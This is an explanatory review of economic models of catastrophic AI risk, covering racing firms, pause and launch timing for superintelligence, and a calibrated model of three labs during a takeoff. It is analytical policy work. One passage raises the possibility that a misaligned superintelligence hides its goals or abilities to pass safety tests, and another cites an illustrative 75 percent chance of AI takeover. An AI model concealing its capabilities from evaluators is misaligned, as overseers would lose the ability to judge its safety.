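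The argument also requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. In an example from their January 2025 slides, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster growth is fatal in this example because protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, too slowly to offset the faster growth in technology.

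### Bringing risky experiments forward

Transition risk depends on how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to that speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years the advance takes, so it multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of how many others are running, so running the experiments sooner doesn't change the cumulative risk. If ζ is above 1, the hazard is strictly convex in speed, so running two experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other. This could happen if rushed teams make more mistakes.

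The table shows the catastrophe probability for a stretch of development that takes ten years at normal speed, with a hazard of 1 percent a year at that speed and no danger afterwards. The numbers are invented.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk, ζ = 1 | Transition risk, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good at the start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half speed | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Normal speed | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
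| Double speed | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% |

The three columns are identical at normal speed. A forecaster who reported a 9.5 percent probability of catastrophe would not help a government decide which row to choose.

Real development probably involves both state risk and transition risk, as does Gan's 2026 model of racing labs. Suppose the yearly hazard is *a* + *bv*², where *v* is speed, *a* is the state risk and *bv*² is a convex transition risk. The cumulative hazard per unit of progress is *a*/*v* + *bv*, which is lowest when *v* is the square root of *a*/*b*. If *a* and *b* are both 1 percent, normal speed is safest. If *a* falls to a quarter of a percent, half speed is safest. The safest speed approaches zero as the state risk disappears, but stays positive while any state risk remains.

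2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes the same conclusion from the December 2025 paper. It goes further, arguing that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". The example doesn't support this, because a world with low state risk and convex transition risk could be safer at a small fraction of its present speed, even though stopping forever would be fatal.

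### Why richer people may buy more safety

Faster growth can also reduce risk by making people richer. As in Jones's model, richer people value survival more relative to extra consumption, so a planner will eventually give up more consumption for safety.

In the December 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with a hazard rate proportional to

technology × (share of possible consumption that people keep)²

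If people kept their consumption fixed and put all the gains from growth into safety, doubling technology would halve the hazard. But for about the first century, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises by 2 percent a year along with technology. After that, safety spending grows fast enough for the hazard to fall, eventually by 0.4 percent a year. Consumption still grows, but in the long run by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2. Economists call a rise and fall like the hazard's a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for inequality.

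The simulation starts in 1949, and its hazard rate reaches 0.1 percent a year in 2024, about 25 years before it peaks. The chance of lasting survival from that point is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

These results assume a curvature of utility of 1.5. If the curvature is 1 or less, the planner never lowers the hazard quickly enough, and catastrophe is certain. The evidence that Lashkari cites against Jones's model implies a curvature below 1, so whether wealth can prevent catastrophe also depends on how much people value extra consumption, which is disputed.

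In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, consumption creates the danger. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that new technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, according to *Summary*, a forum post about a paper of his. The 2024 draft makes the danger depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

Their assumption that policy is optimal is harder to defend. If governments spend much less on safety than the planner would, growth may increase the danger without producing the protection. Chevalier estimates that asteroid defence implies a value of life only a tenth of that in Jones's method, which gives some reason to doubt that policy is optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower growth safer. They also stress that their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous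 technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

Optimal safety spending can even change the result for convex transition risk. With the values in the simulation, a brief acceleration after the planner has begun spending on safety lowers cumulative risk whenever ζ is below 5, rather than only when it is below 1. But this depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same whether one laboratory or ten might cause an outbreak. Protective equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for each laboratory.

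### Two firms that can end the danger by stopping

Competing companies don't choose as a single planner would. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also preferred this but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this problem with a model of two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. Stopping is irreversible. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced firm is still developing, there is a risk of disaster that depends on how advanced its technology is. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. All the risk is transition risk, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits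 with no further risk of disaster.

A firm that expects its rival to stay where it is should stop when

proportional rise in profit from advancing a little further ≤ hazard rate

If another month of development would raise all future profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent risk of losing them, the firm should stop. Jones's planner also faces danger only while consumption is growing, and follows the same rule with utility in place of profit.

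When both firms can see each other stop, this rule sets a ceiling and a floor for the frontier, the highest level of technology that either firm reaches. The ceiling is the level at which two equally advanced firms would each stop if the other did. The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The ceiling is usually higher than the floor because when two firms are equally advanced, an advance by one also takes business from a close rival.

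In one of the paper's examples, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of technology. The firms compete for shares of it, which adds 0.5 to the gain from advancing when they are level. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. Adding up the hazard gives these catastrophe probabilities.

| | Frontier stops at | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
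| Firms always split the prize evenly | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor when they compete for shares | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling when they compete for shares | 3.5 | 78% |

Neither firm passes the ceiling in equilibrium. If one stops there, the other sees it immediately and has no reason to continue, so either can end the race by stopping. If a firm stopped before the ceiling, its rival could continue and take a larger share. With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the ceiling. In general, a higher hazard lowers both bounds, so firms stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous.

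### Slow news and low trust

The ceiling can fail if firms learn late that a rival has stopped. Until the rival finds out, the firm that stopped loses business and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

In another example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and falls at 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1 a year and the hazard is 1 a year, or a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat past the ceiling. How far they go past it is roughly proportional to the detection time.

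Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and will never stop. If detection takes two years on average in this example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or never stop.
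- Above 17 percent, two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever. At 50 percent, the probability is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The formulas imply that firms need more trust in each other to stop when the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless each firm believes its rival is at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

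Faster detection can also make cooperation harder. When firms put the chance of rationality at about 8 percent, they can agree to stop at the same moment if detection takes more than 2.3 years. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 years, each would keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than 0.6 years, one firm can risk stopping first because the news arrives soon enough.

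### The same race when the danger persists

Towards the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider what would happen if the hazard continued after both firms had stopped. Stopping then avoids only the additional hazard that further progress would create. With a rival that stays where it is, a firm should stop when

proportional rise in profit ≤ (rise in the hazard rate) / (discount rate + hazard rate)

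Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent, and one more unit of technology would raise profit by 12 percent and the yearly hazard by 2 percentage points. The table shows whether the firm would gain by advancing slightly.

| Present hazard rate | Danger ends when development stops | Danger persists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | Advance, since 12% is above 5% | Stop, since 12% is below 20% |
| 15% a year | Stop, since 12% is below 15% | Advance, since 12% is above 10% |

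The answers reverse in both rows. When stopping ends the danger, a high hazard is a strong reason to stop. When the danger persists, a high hazard means the firm will probably lose its future profits anyway, so it has less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. In that case, a severe but constant hazard gives the firm no reason to stop, because further progress doesn't make it worse.

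In the earlier contest for shares, this change removes the ceiling, because firms that are level gain 0.8 from advancing and the right-hand side of the new condition always stays below 0.4.

### Pacing development behind a safety threshold

Their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, adds a way for a persistent danger to end. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g*. Firms can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and they can pause and resume. The threshold rises more slowly than a firm develops at full speed, so *g* is below 1.

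If *D* is the distance by which the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, the hazard rate is

- 0 if *D* is zero or less
- λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* is above zero

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in danger at the threshold, and φ (phi) is a further hazard that grows with distance, but never at an increasing rate. If a pause begins above the threshold, the danger continues for *D*/*g* years, until safety catches up.

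Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's. If both develop at full speed, profits grow by α − β a year. If both start at the threshold and advance at the same speed as safety, which the paper calls pacing, profits grow by *g*(α − β) and there is no danger. With a discount rate of *r*, and profits measured relative to their starting level, the two futures are worth

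pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + effective hazard)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, possibly rising hazard. Pacing is at least as good as racing for both firms when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

For example, if *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, profits grow by 4 percent a year under racing and 2 percent under pacing. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so it is better for the firms only if the effective hazard is below 2 percent a year.

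A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, determines whether racing is an equilibrium. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this cutoff is 5 percent a year.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria when choices depend only on current capability and safety |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Firms race, and can't sustain pacing from the threshold |
| From 2 to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing is possible, but always racing is not |

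Below the lower cutoff, even threats can't keep firms at the threshold, because a firm that races from there earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, and that is more than it gets from pacing. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above the upper cutoff, the leading firm would gain by slowing to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because the time without danger is worth more than the lead it gives up.

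Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier because firms sacrifice less growth while waiting for safety. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 1 and 2.5 percent a year.

### What the effective hazard hides

Like the equivalent catastrophe probability, the effective hazard is a single number that can be used to make a particular choice correctly, but it does not forecast when disaster will happen. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 5 percent, a constant hazard of 2 percent a year has the same effective hazard as one that starts at zero and rises by about 0.085 percentage points with each year of racing. Firms at the threshold would be equally willing to race in both cases, but disaster in the early years is much less likely with the rising hazard.

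| Years of racing | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 16% |
| 50 | 63% | 66% |

After ten years of racing under the rising hazard, a firm would probably have seen nothing go wrong. The effective hazard also depends on the discount rate, so two firms that agree about every danger can calculate different values for it.

### Starting too far ahead

Pacing may no longer be possible if firms are already well above the threshold. They then have to give up growth while safety catches up, and the danger continues in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 3 percent a year and the same values as before, the paper's formulas imply that two equally capable firms will pause only if catching up takes no more than 6.4 years. A pause of that length carries a 17 percent risk of disaster. If the firms are further ahead, they race, and disaster is certain eventually.

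As the hazard rises, the firms at first become more patient. At 20 percent a year, they will wait up to 14.6 years. But at 50 percent, the limit falls to 9.8 years, because they are unlikely to survive a long pause. The "nothing left to lose" effect appears in this model too, although a higher hazard always favours pacing when firms start at the threshold.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Companies often develop a system internally before they release it, so a rival may not notice that one of them has started to race. The paper models this as a fixed lag, during which new capability creates neither profit nor danger. The longest lag at which pacing survives depends on the hazard. With a constant hazard and the values used here, it is

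| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 1.1 years |
| 2.5% a year | 5.6 years |
| 3% a year | 11.8 years |

Above the upper cutoff of 5 percent, pacing holds however long the lag is. Shorter lags therefore help most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could reveal internal progress sooner.

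### Which conclusions depend on the hazard

Several conclusions hold in both games. Firms can end up racing even when both would prefer to slow down together, so persuading each of them that a joint slowdown would be better isn't enough. Delays in learning what a rival is doing can also sustain a race. Firms can sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention if the danger to their own profits is large enough.

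The value of a pause depends on whether stopping ends the danger. Suppose two firms start at the threshold, race for four years with a hazard of 3 percent a year, and then stop. If only development is dangerous, their cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 11 percent. If the danger persists until safety catches up, with *g* = 0.5, the firms need another four years to become safe, and the probability rises to 21 percent. If safety never catches up, the hazard continues indefinitely and catastrophe is eventually certain.

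A higher hazard always brings the stop forward in the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, but it can prolong a race when the danger persists after firms stop. The clearest evidence is the revised stopping rule, which changes only the hazard. Comparing the two papers' main results is less conclusive, because firms in the September paper can also resume development, and safety improves while they wait.

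That improvement explains an apparent conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Both they and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyse state risk, yet faster development tends to reduce the risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and makes disaster certain in the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology and the wealth it creates bring safety, so a world that stops developing stays dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety advances at its own speed, like the protective measures in the 2025 slides that improve over time. Waiting then reduces the danger, as it also can in Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

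Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the kind of safety work. Researchers can write emergency plans and train inspectors during a pause, but they may need more capable systems to discover how those systems fail. If pausing development also stopped the safety threshold from rising, firms above it would gain no safety by waiting. Classifying a danger as state risk therefore isn't enough to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

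### Losses that firms leave out

In both games, firms care about disaster only because it would end their own profits. The September paper notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

Adding outsiders lowers the acceptable risk here, as it did in Han and colleagues' race. Suppose a firm has no rival, outsiders would lose nine times as much as the firm in a disaster, and outsiders gain nothing from further progress. If danger ends when development stops, a firm whose profit would rise by 12 percent stops at a hazard of 12 percent, but society would want it to stop at 1.2 percent.

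Better monitoring and more trust can bring competing firms closer to the point where they would choose to stop together, but that point may still be far too dangerous for everyone else. In the contest for shares, two rational firms that see everything the other does and trust each other completely can still run a 78 percent risk of disaster.

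## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for everyone now alive, not just for competing firms. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so never building one might also mean that people die who could have been saved.

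Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective. It counts the interests of existing people and gives no weight to anyone who might be born later.

### Launching now or never

The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

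(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400

or about 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be incurable, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the limit falls to 33 percent. Someone who puts the chance of universal death at 50 percent would expect 700 years from launching in the first case and 30 in the second. The same probability therefore supports launching in one case and refusing in the other.

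Bostrom then adds a discount rate and allows that life after success may be better than life today, and that each extra year may matter less to someone who already expects a long life. For the last change, he uses a curvature at which doubling the length of a life multiplies its value by about 1.7. The paper's formulas give these limits for a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
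|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and life is twice as good after success | 72% |
| The same again, and extra years matter less in a long life | 61% |
| 60 years after success | 33% |
| 60 years, discounted by 3% a year | 15% |

In this model, a successful launch ends all danger from AI, so the only AI risk is transition risk. If a successful system still had a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, life expectancy after launch would be about 93 years instead of 1,400. Without discounting, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe at launch would then be 57 percent.

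### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if the launch happens today, and it falls at a proportional rate *r* as safety work continues. Until the launch, people die of other causes at a rate *m*₀ of 2.5 percent (1/40) a year. After a successful launch, the death rate drops to *m*₁, which is 1/1,400 a year.

The best launch date follows from the effects of a short delay, ε:

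- The catastrophe probability falls by *rp*ε. Surviving the launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years, so this gains *rp*ε/*m*₁.
- A person who survives the delay has also lived for an extra time ε.
- The person dies during the delay with probability *m*₀ε, and so loses a prospect worth (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years.

At the best date the gains equal the loss, which gives

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk has fallen to 19 percent. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent.

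Some readers complained that the life expectancy of 1,400 years after success was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it was only an illustration. Raising it to a million years shortens the best wait only slightly, from 9.4 years to 9.1. Lowering it to 60 years has a larger effect, lengthening the best wait to 19.5 years.

### Binder's condition

Bostrom cites a simpler model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), in which the only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a good future. The best date comes when

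proportional growth in the chance of success = background hazard rate

For example, if the chance of a safe launch is 80 percent and rises by 2 percentage points a year, its relative growth is 2.5 percent a year, so waiting is worthwhile if the background hazard is below 2.5 percent a year. Bostrom's condition is the same except for the small term *m*₁, which reflects the value of the time people live through while waiting.

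The two models differ much more in their background hazard. For Bostrom it is the chance that a person dies, and for Binder it is the chance that humanity goes extinct from some other cause. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year and safety work again cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, Binder's condition for launching is met when the risk reaches 0.9 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years instead of eight months, even though both planners assume the same catastrophe probability for every possible launch date.

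A government that fears for its own survival would use a higher hazard in the model than humanity as a whole should, and so would launch sooner. Binder warns that sharing a safety technique could therefore backfire if it leads such a government to launch while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

The next table applies Bostrom's formula to a system with a starting risk of 50 percent.

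| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | People who die while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 20% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 9% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 4% |

With progress of 1 percent a year, a year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived the launch, so the delay lowers the average person's chance of a long life by 1.25 percentage points. At this starting risk, waiting is worthwhile only if progress is faster than about 2.3 percent a year.

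Very fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove. The wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 7.5 percent a year.

An early launch date is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the launch is. The table's two earliest launches carry risks of 50 percent and 1 percent.

### A short pause once the system exists

Safety progress probably won't be steady. Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, researchers can study only weaker ones. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they can test the real system and use it to help with research, followed by a slowdown as they run out of easy problems. One of the paper's scenarios has these stages, shown here for a system with a starting risk of 20 percent.

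| Stage after the system exists | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Afterwards | 2% | Falls slowly |

With a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after success and a diminishing value of extra years, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when progress drops from 25 to 5 percent a year. The best pause is 3.6 months if the system's starting risk is 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. These pauses also end when progress slows.

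Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should build the system quickly and then pause before using it widely. But hurrying can raise the probability of catastrophe. In another scenario, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until the system exists. If nobody speeds up development, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system arrives and launch at a risk of about 20 percent. If people could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to pause for the same length of time and launch at about 26 percent, accepting 6 percentage points more risk to launch five years sooner.

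The calculation also assumes that hurrying adds no danger. If rushed teams make more mistakes, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case of convex transition risk, the argument for hurrying is weaker.

The best pause also depends on death rates during the pause. If ordinary death rates doubled once the system existed, perhaps because weaker AI had spread biological weapons, the best pause in the table's scenario would fall from 1.3 years to about 6.6 months. If medicine had already cut death rates to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would still be 1.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, but 5.1 years at 1.5 percent. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper never estimates how likely such medical progress is without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify waiting longer, but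 noted that progress on longevity has been slow so far.

Bostrom prefers that a leading developer carry out the pause by using its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which might cover the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one. Governments could impose a longer pause, but it would be more likely to become permanent or to drive development into secret or military projects. One critic replied that many of these dangers are ways a pause could fail, so they don't count against a successful one.

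### Making a system safer and finding out how safe it is

The last version of the model separates two kinds of safety work that the earlier versions combine into a single rate of safety progress. Engineers can change a system so that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe. They can also test it, which doesn't change the system but helps people decide whether to launch.

When the system first exists, its catastrophe probability is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and nobody knows which. Safety work lowers the true risk on the same schedule as before. Each time this work cuts the risk by another 20 percent, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. For example, a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten.

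The average risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives an average risk of 24 percent after a pass and 64 percent after a failure. The chance of a pass is 60 percent, so the average over both results is still 40 percent. People can now treat the two cases differently, although the test itself has made nothing safer.

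To use this information, Bostrom looks for a policy rather than a fixed launch date. A policy is a rule for whether to launch or wait at each moment, given the test results so far. A computer finds the best policy by working backwards from the last possible date. In the scenario with the stages shown above, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent.

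The next table compares the best policy with the best fixed date. The scenarios differ only in how fast the risk falls during the five-year stage.

| Fall in risk during the five-year stage | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

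Tests increase expected utility by about 3 to 4 percent in both rows. In the second row they also raise the catastrophe probability, because systems that pass can launch about two years sooner on average. Someone who looked only at that probability would conclude that the tests had made things worse.

An example that isn't in the paper compares the value of the two kinds of safety work. Suppose success gives 60 years of life and people must either launch now or never launch. At an average risk of 40 percent, launching gives an expected 36 years, so they should refuse and keep the 40 years they have without it. If they can run the first test, they should launch after a pass and refuse after a failure, which raises life expectancy to about 43.4 years. Without the test, engineers would have to cut the risk from 40 to 28 percent to achieve the same gain, and catastrophe would still be more likely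 than the 14 percent chance with the test.

If success gives 1,400 years, the test has no value in this now-or-never choice, because even 64 percent is far below the 97 percent limit. The test becomes useful again if people can respond to a failure by waiting.

The tests in the model are also unusually hard to fool. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and argues that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or abilities. If the two riskiest types of system in Bostrom's model could always pass, a pass would lower the average risk only from 40 percent to 38 percent. In the 60-year example, people would then have to refuse to launch even after a pass. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

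### The missing future generations

Häggström, a mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his views about AI, finds the paper's focus on existing people reckless. Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Häggström calls the paper's statement that it leaves out these future people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown any policy that readers draw from the paper.

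In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct, but he thought it could be one part of a more plausible view and was worth analysing separately. He also thought that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

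Another commenter calculated how much a little concern for future generations could delay the launch. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best date for existing people is eight months away and gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait 11 years. Under the paper's formula, the risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19. With these numbers, at least, the case for an early launch depends on giving future people almost no weight.

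Jan Kulveit objected that counting existing people's life-years leaves out their other wishes, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. This reply covers only relatives who are already alive, and Bostrom accepted that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

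### Outcomes other than success and extinction

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could more generally represent the expected share of people the launch would kill. A commenter pointed out that the now-or-never model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years in either case. Most people would find the certain death of 97 percent abhorrent, but anyone who values future generations should consider the 97 percent chance of extinction worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

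Bostrom answered that the model shows only which risks raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

The paper also suggests that people could accept a higher probability of misaligned superintelligence than of extinction, plausibly as high as 100 percent, because a misaligned system might not kill everyone. This depends on what happens to the survivors. If misalignment were certain and killed half of all people, launching would raise average life expectancy only if the other half lived more than another 80 years.

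Several commenters feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, but the model includes no such outcomes. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe in the now-or-never choice would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

The benefits of success could also be unequal. If only a tenth of people received the life-extending treatment and the rest still lived for 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77 percent. But if people knew in advance who would receive the treatment, nine out of ten would have no reason to accept any risk.

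### One launch and one decision

Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a series of advances and gradual adoption. He says his main considerations should carry over to that case, but he doesn't model it. Gradual adoption could change the answer, because people could learn from harm in a small part of the economy and withdraw the system, as in Gans's model. They might also gain some of the medical benefits from narrower AI systems without launching a superintelligence. A now-or-never choice excludes both possibilities, and the timing model lets people learn only before the launch.

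It is also unclear who should make the decision. Häggström argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Replying to a similar point from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He said that an analysis of the AI decision is likewise useful, whoever ought to make it.

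People would probably disagree about the best launch date even if they all accepted the same forecast. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the timing formula gives a best date about four months away for someone with a life expectancy of 10 years, when the risk is 48 percent. For someone with a life expectancy of 60 years, the best date is almost 13 years away, when the risk is 13 percent. An early launch would expose young people who voted against it to the full risk. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many old and sick people, would favour an earlier launch.

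## A 2026 calibration: why racing labs go fast and what safety effort buys

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) models three labs that each choose their own speed, whereas Bostrom models a single planner. The labs race through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan asks how much faster the labs get through this period than they would under a rule that bound them all, and how much danger the extra speed adds.

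### Where the 75 percent comes from

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies for it. Its staff spent about a week drafting the post, which suggests ways for the US government to slow AI development. One is to cap the risk each company may take, as estimated by outside assessors. In the example, three companies going at full speed would take 18 months and run a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap would lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

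The 75 and 40 percent figures are judgments that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard AI systems are to align. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the main results at 25 percent.

To estimate from the 40 percent how productive safety research is, Gan assumes the cap would have the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues but total compute stays constant. The AI Futures Project, however, wanted most of the extra time to come late in the takeoff, when hurrying is riskier and AI systems can help with safety research. The productivity estimate therefore depends on Gan's assumption as well as on the group's judgment.

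### Capability, knowledge and danger

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. It grows according to

capability gained per month = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

*K* is a lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The factor φ (phi) rises tenfold over the takeoff, because better AI speeds up AI research. At full speed, *x* is 50 percent, and the second half of the capability range takes only about 3 of the 18 months. Halving *x* delays the end by 4.1 months, because a slower lab reaches the later stages with more compute.

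Labs also build up safety knowledge, *S*:

knowledge gained per month = σ × [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)]

Here *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety research, normally 5 percent, and σ (sigma) is the productivity of that research, 0.086 a month in the calibration. Knowledge then reduces the danger from every later system:

hazard rate = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × capability gained per month] × *e*^(−*S*)

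The first term in brackets is state risk and the second is transition risk. A year of safety research at the usual share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. At full speed the two kinds of risk contribute equally, and three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

### What a month of delay is worth

Adding up the hazard over levels of capability shows how delay affects it:

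*H* = sum over levels of [*h*/pace + *k*] × *e*^(−*S* on reaching that level)

A slower lab reaches each level with more knowledge, which lowers the cumulative hazard *H*, but it also spends longer at each level, which raises *H*. Gan calls the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay the "value of a month". At racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers *H* by 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, so the value of a month is about 0.083 (the figures are rounded).

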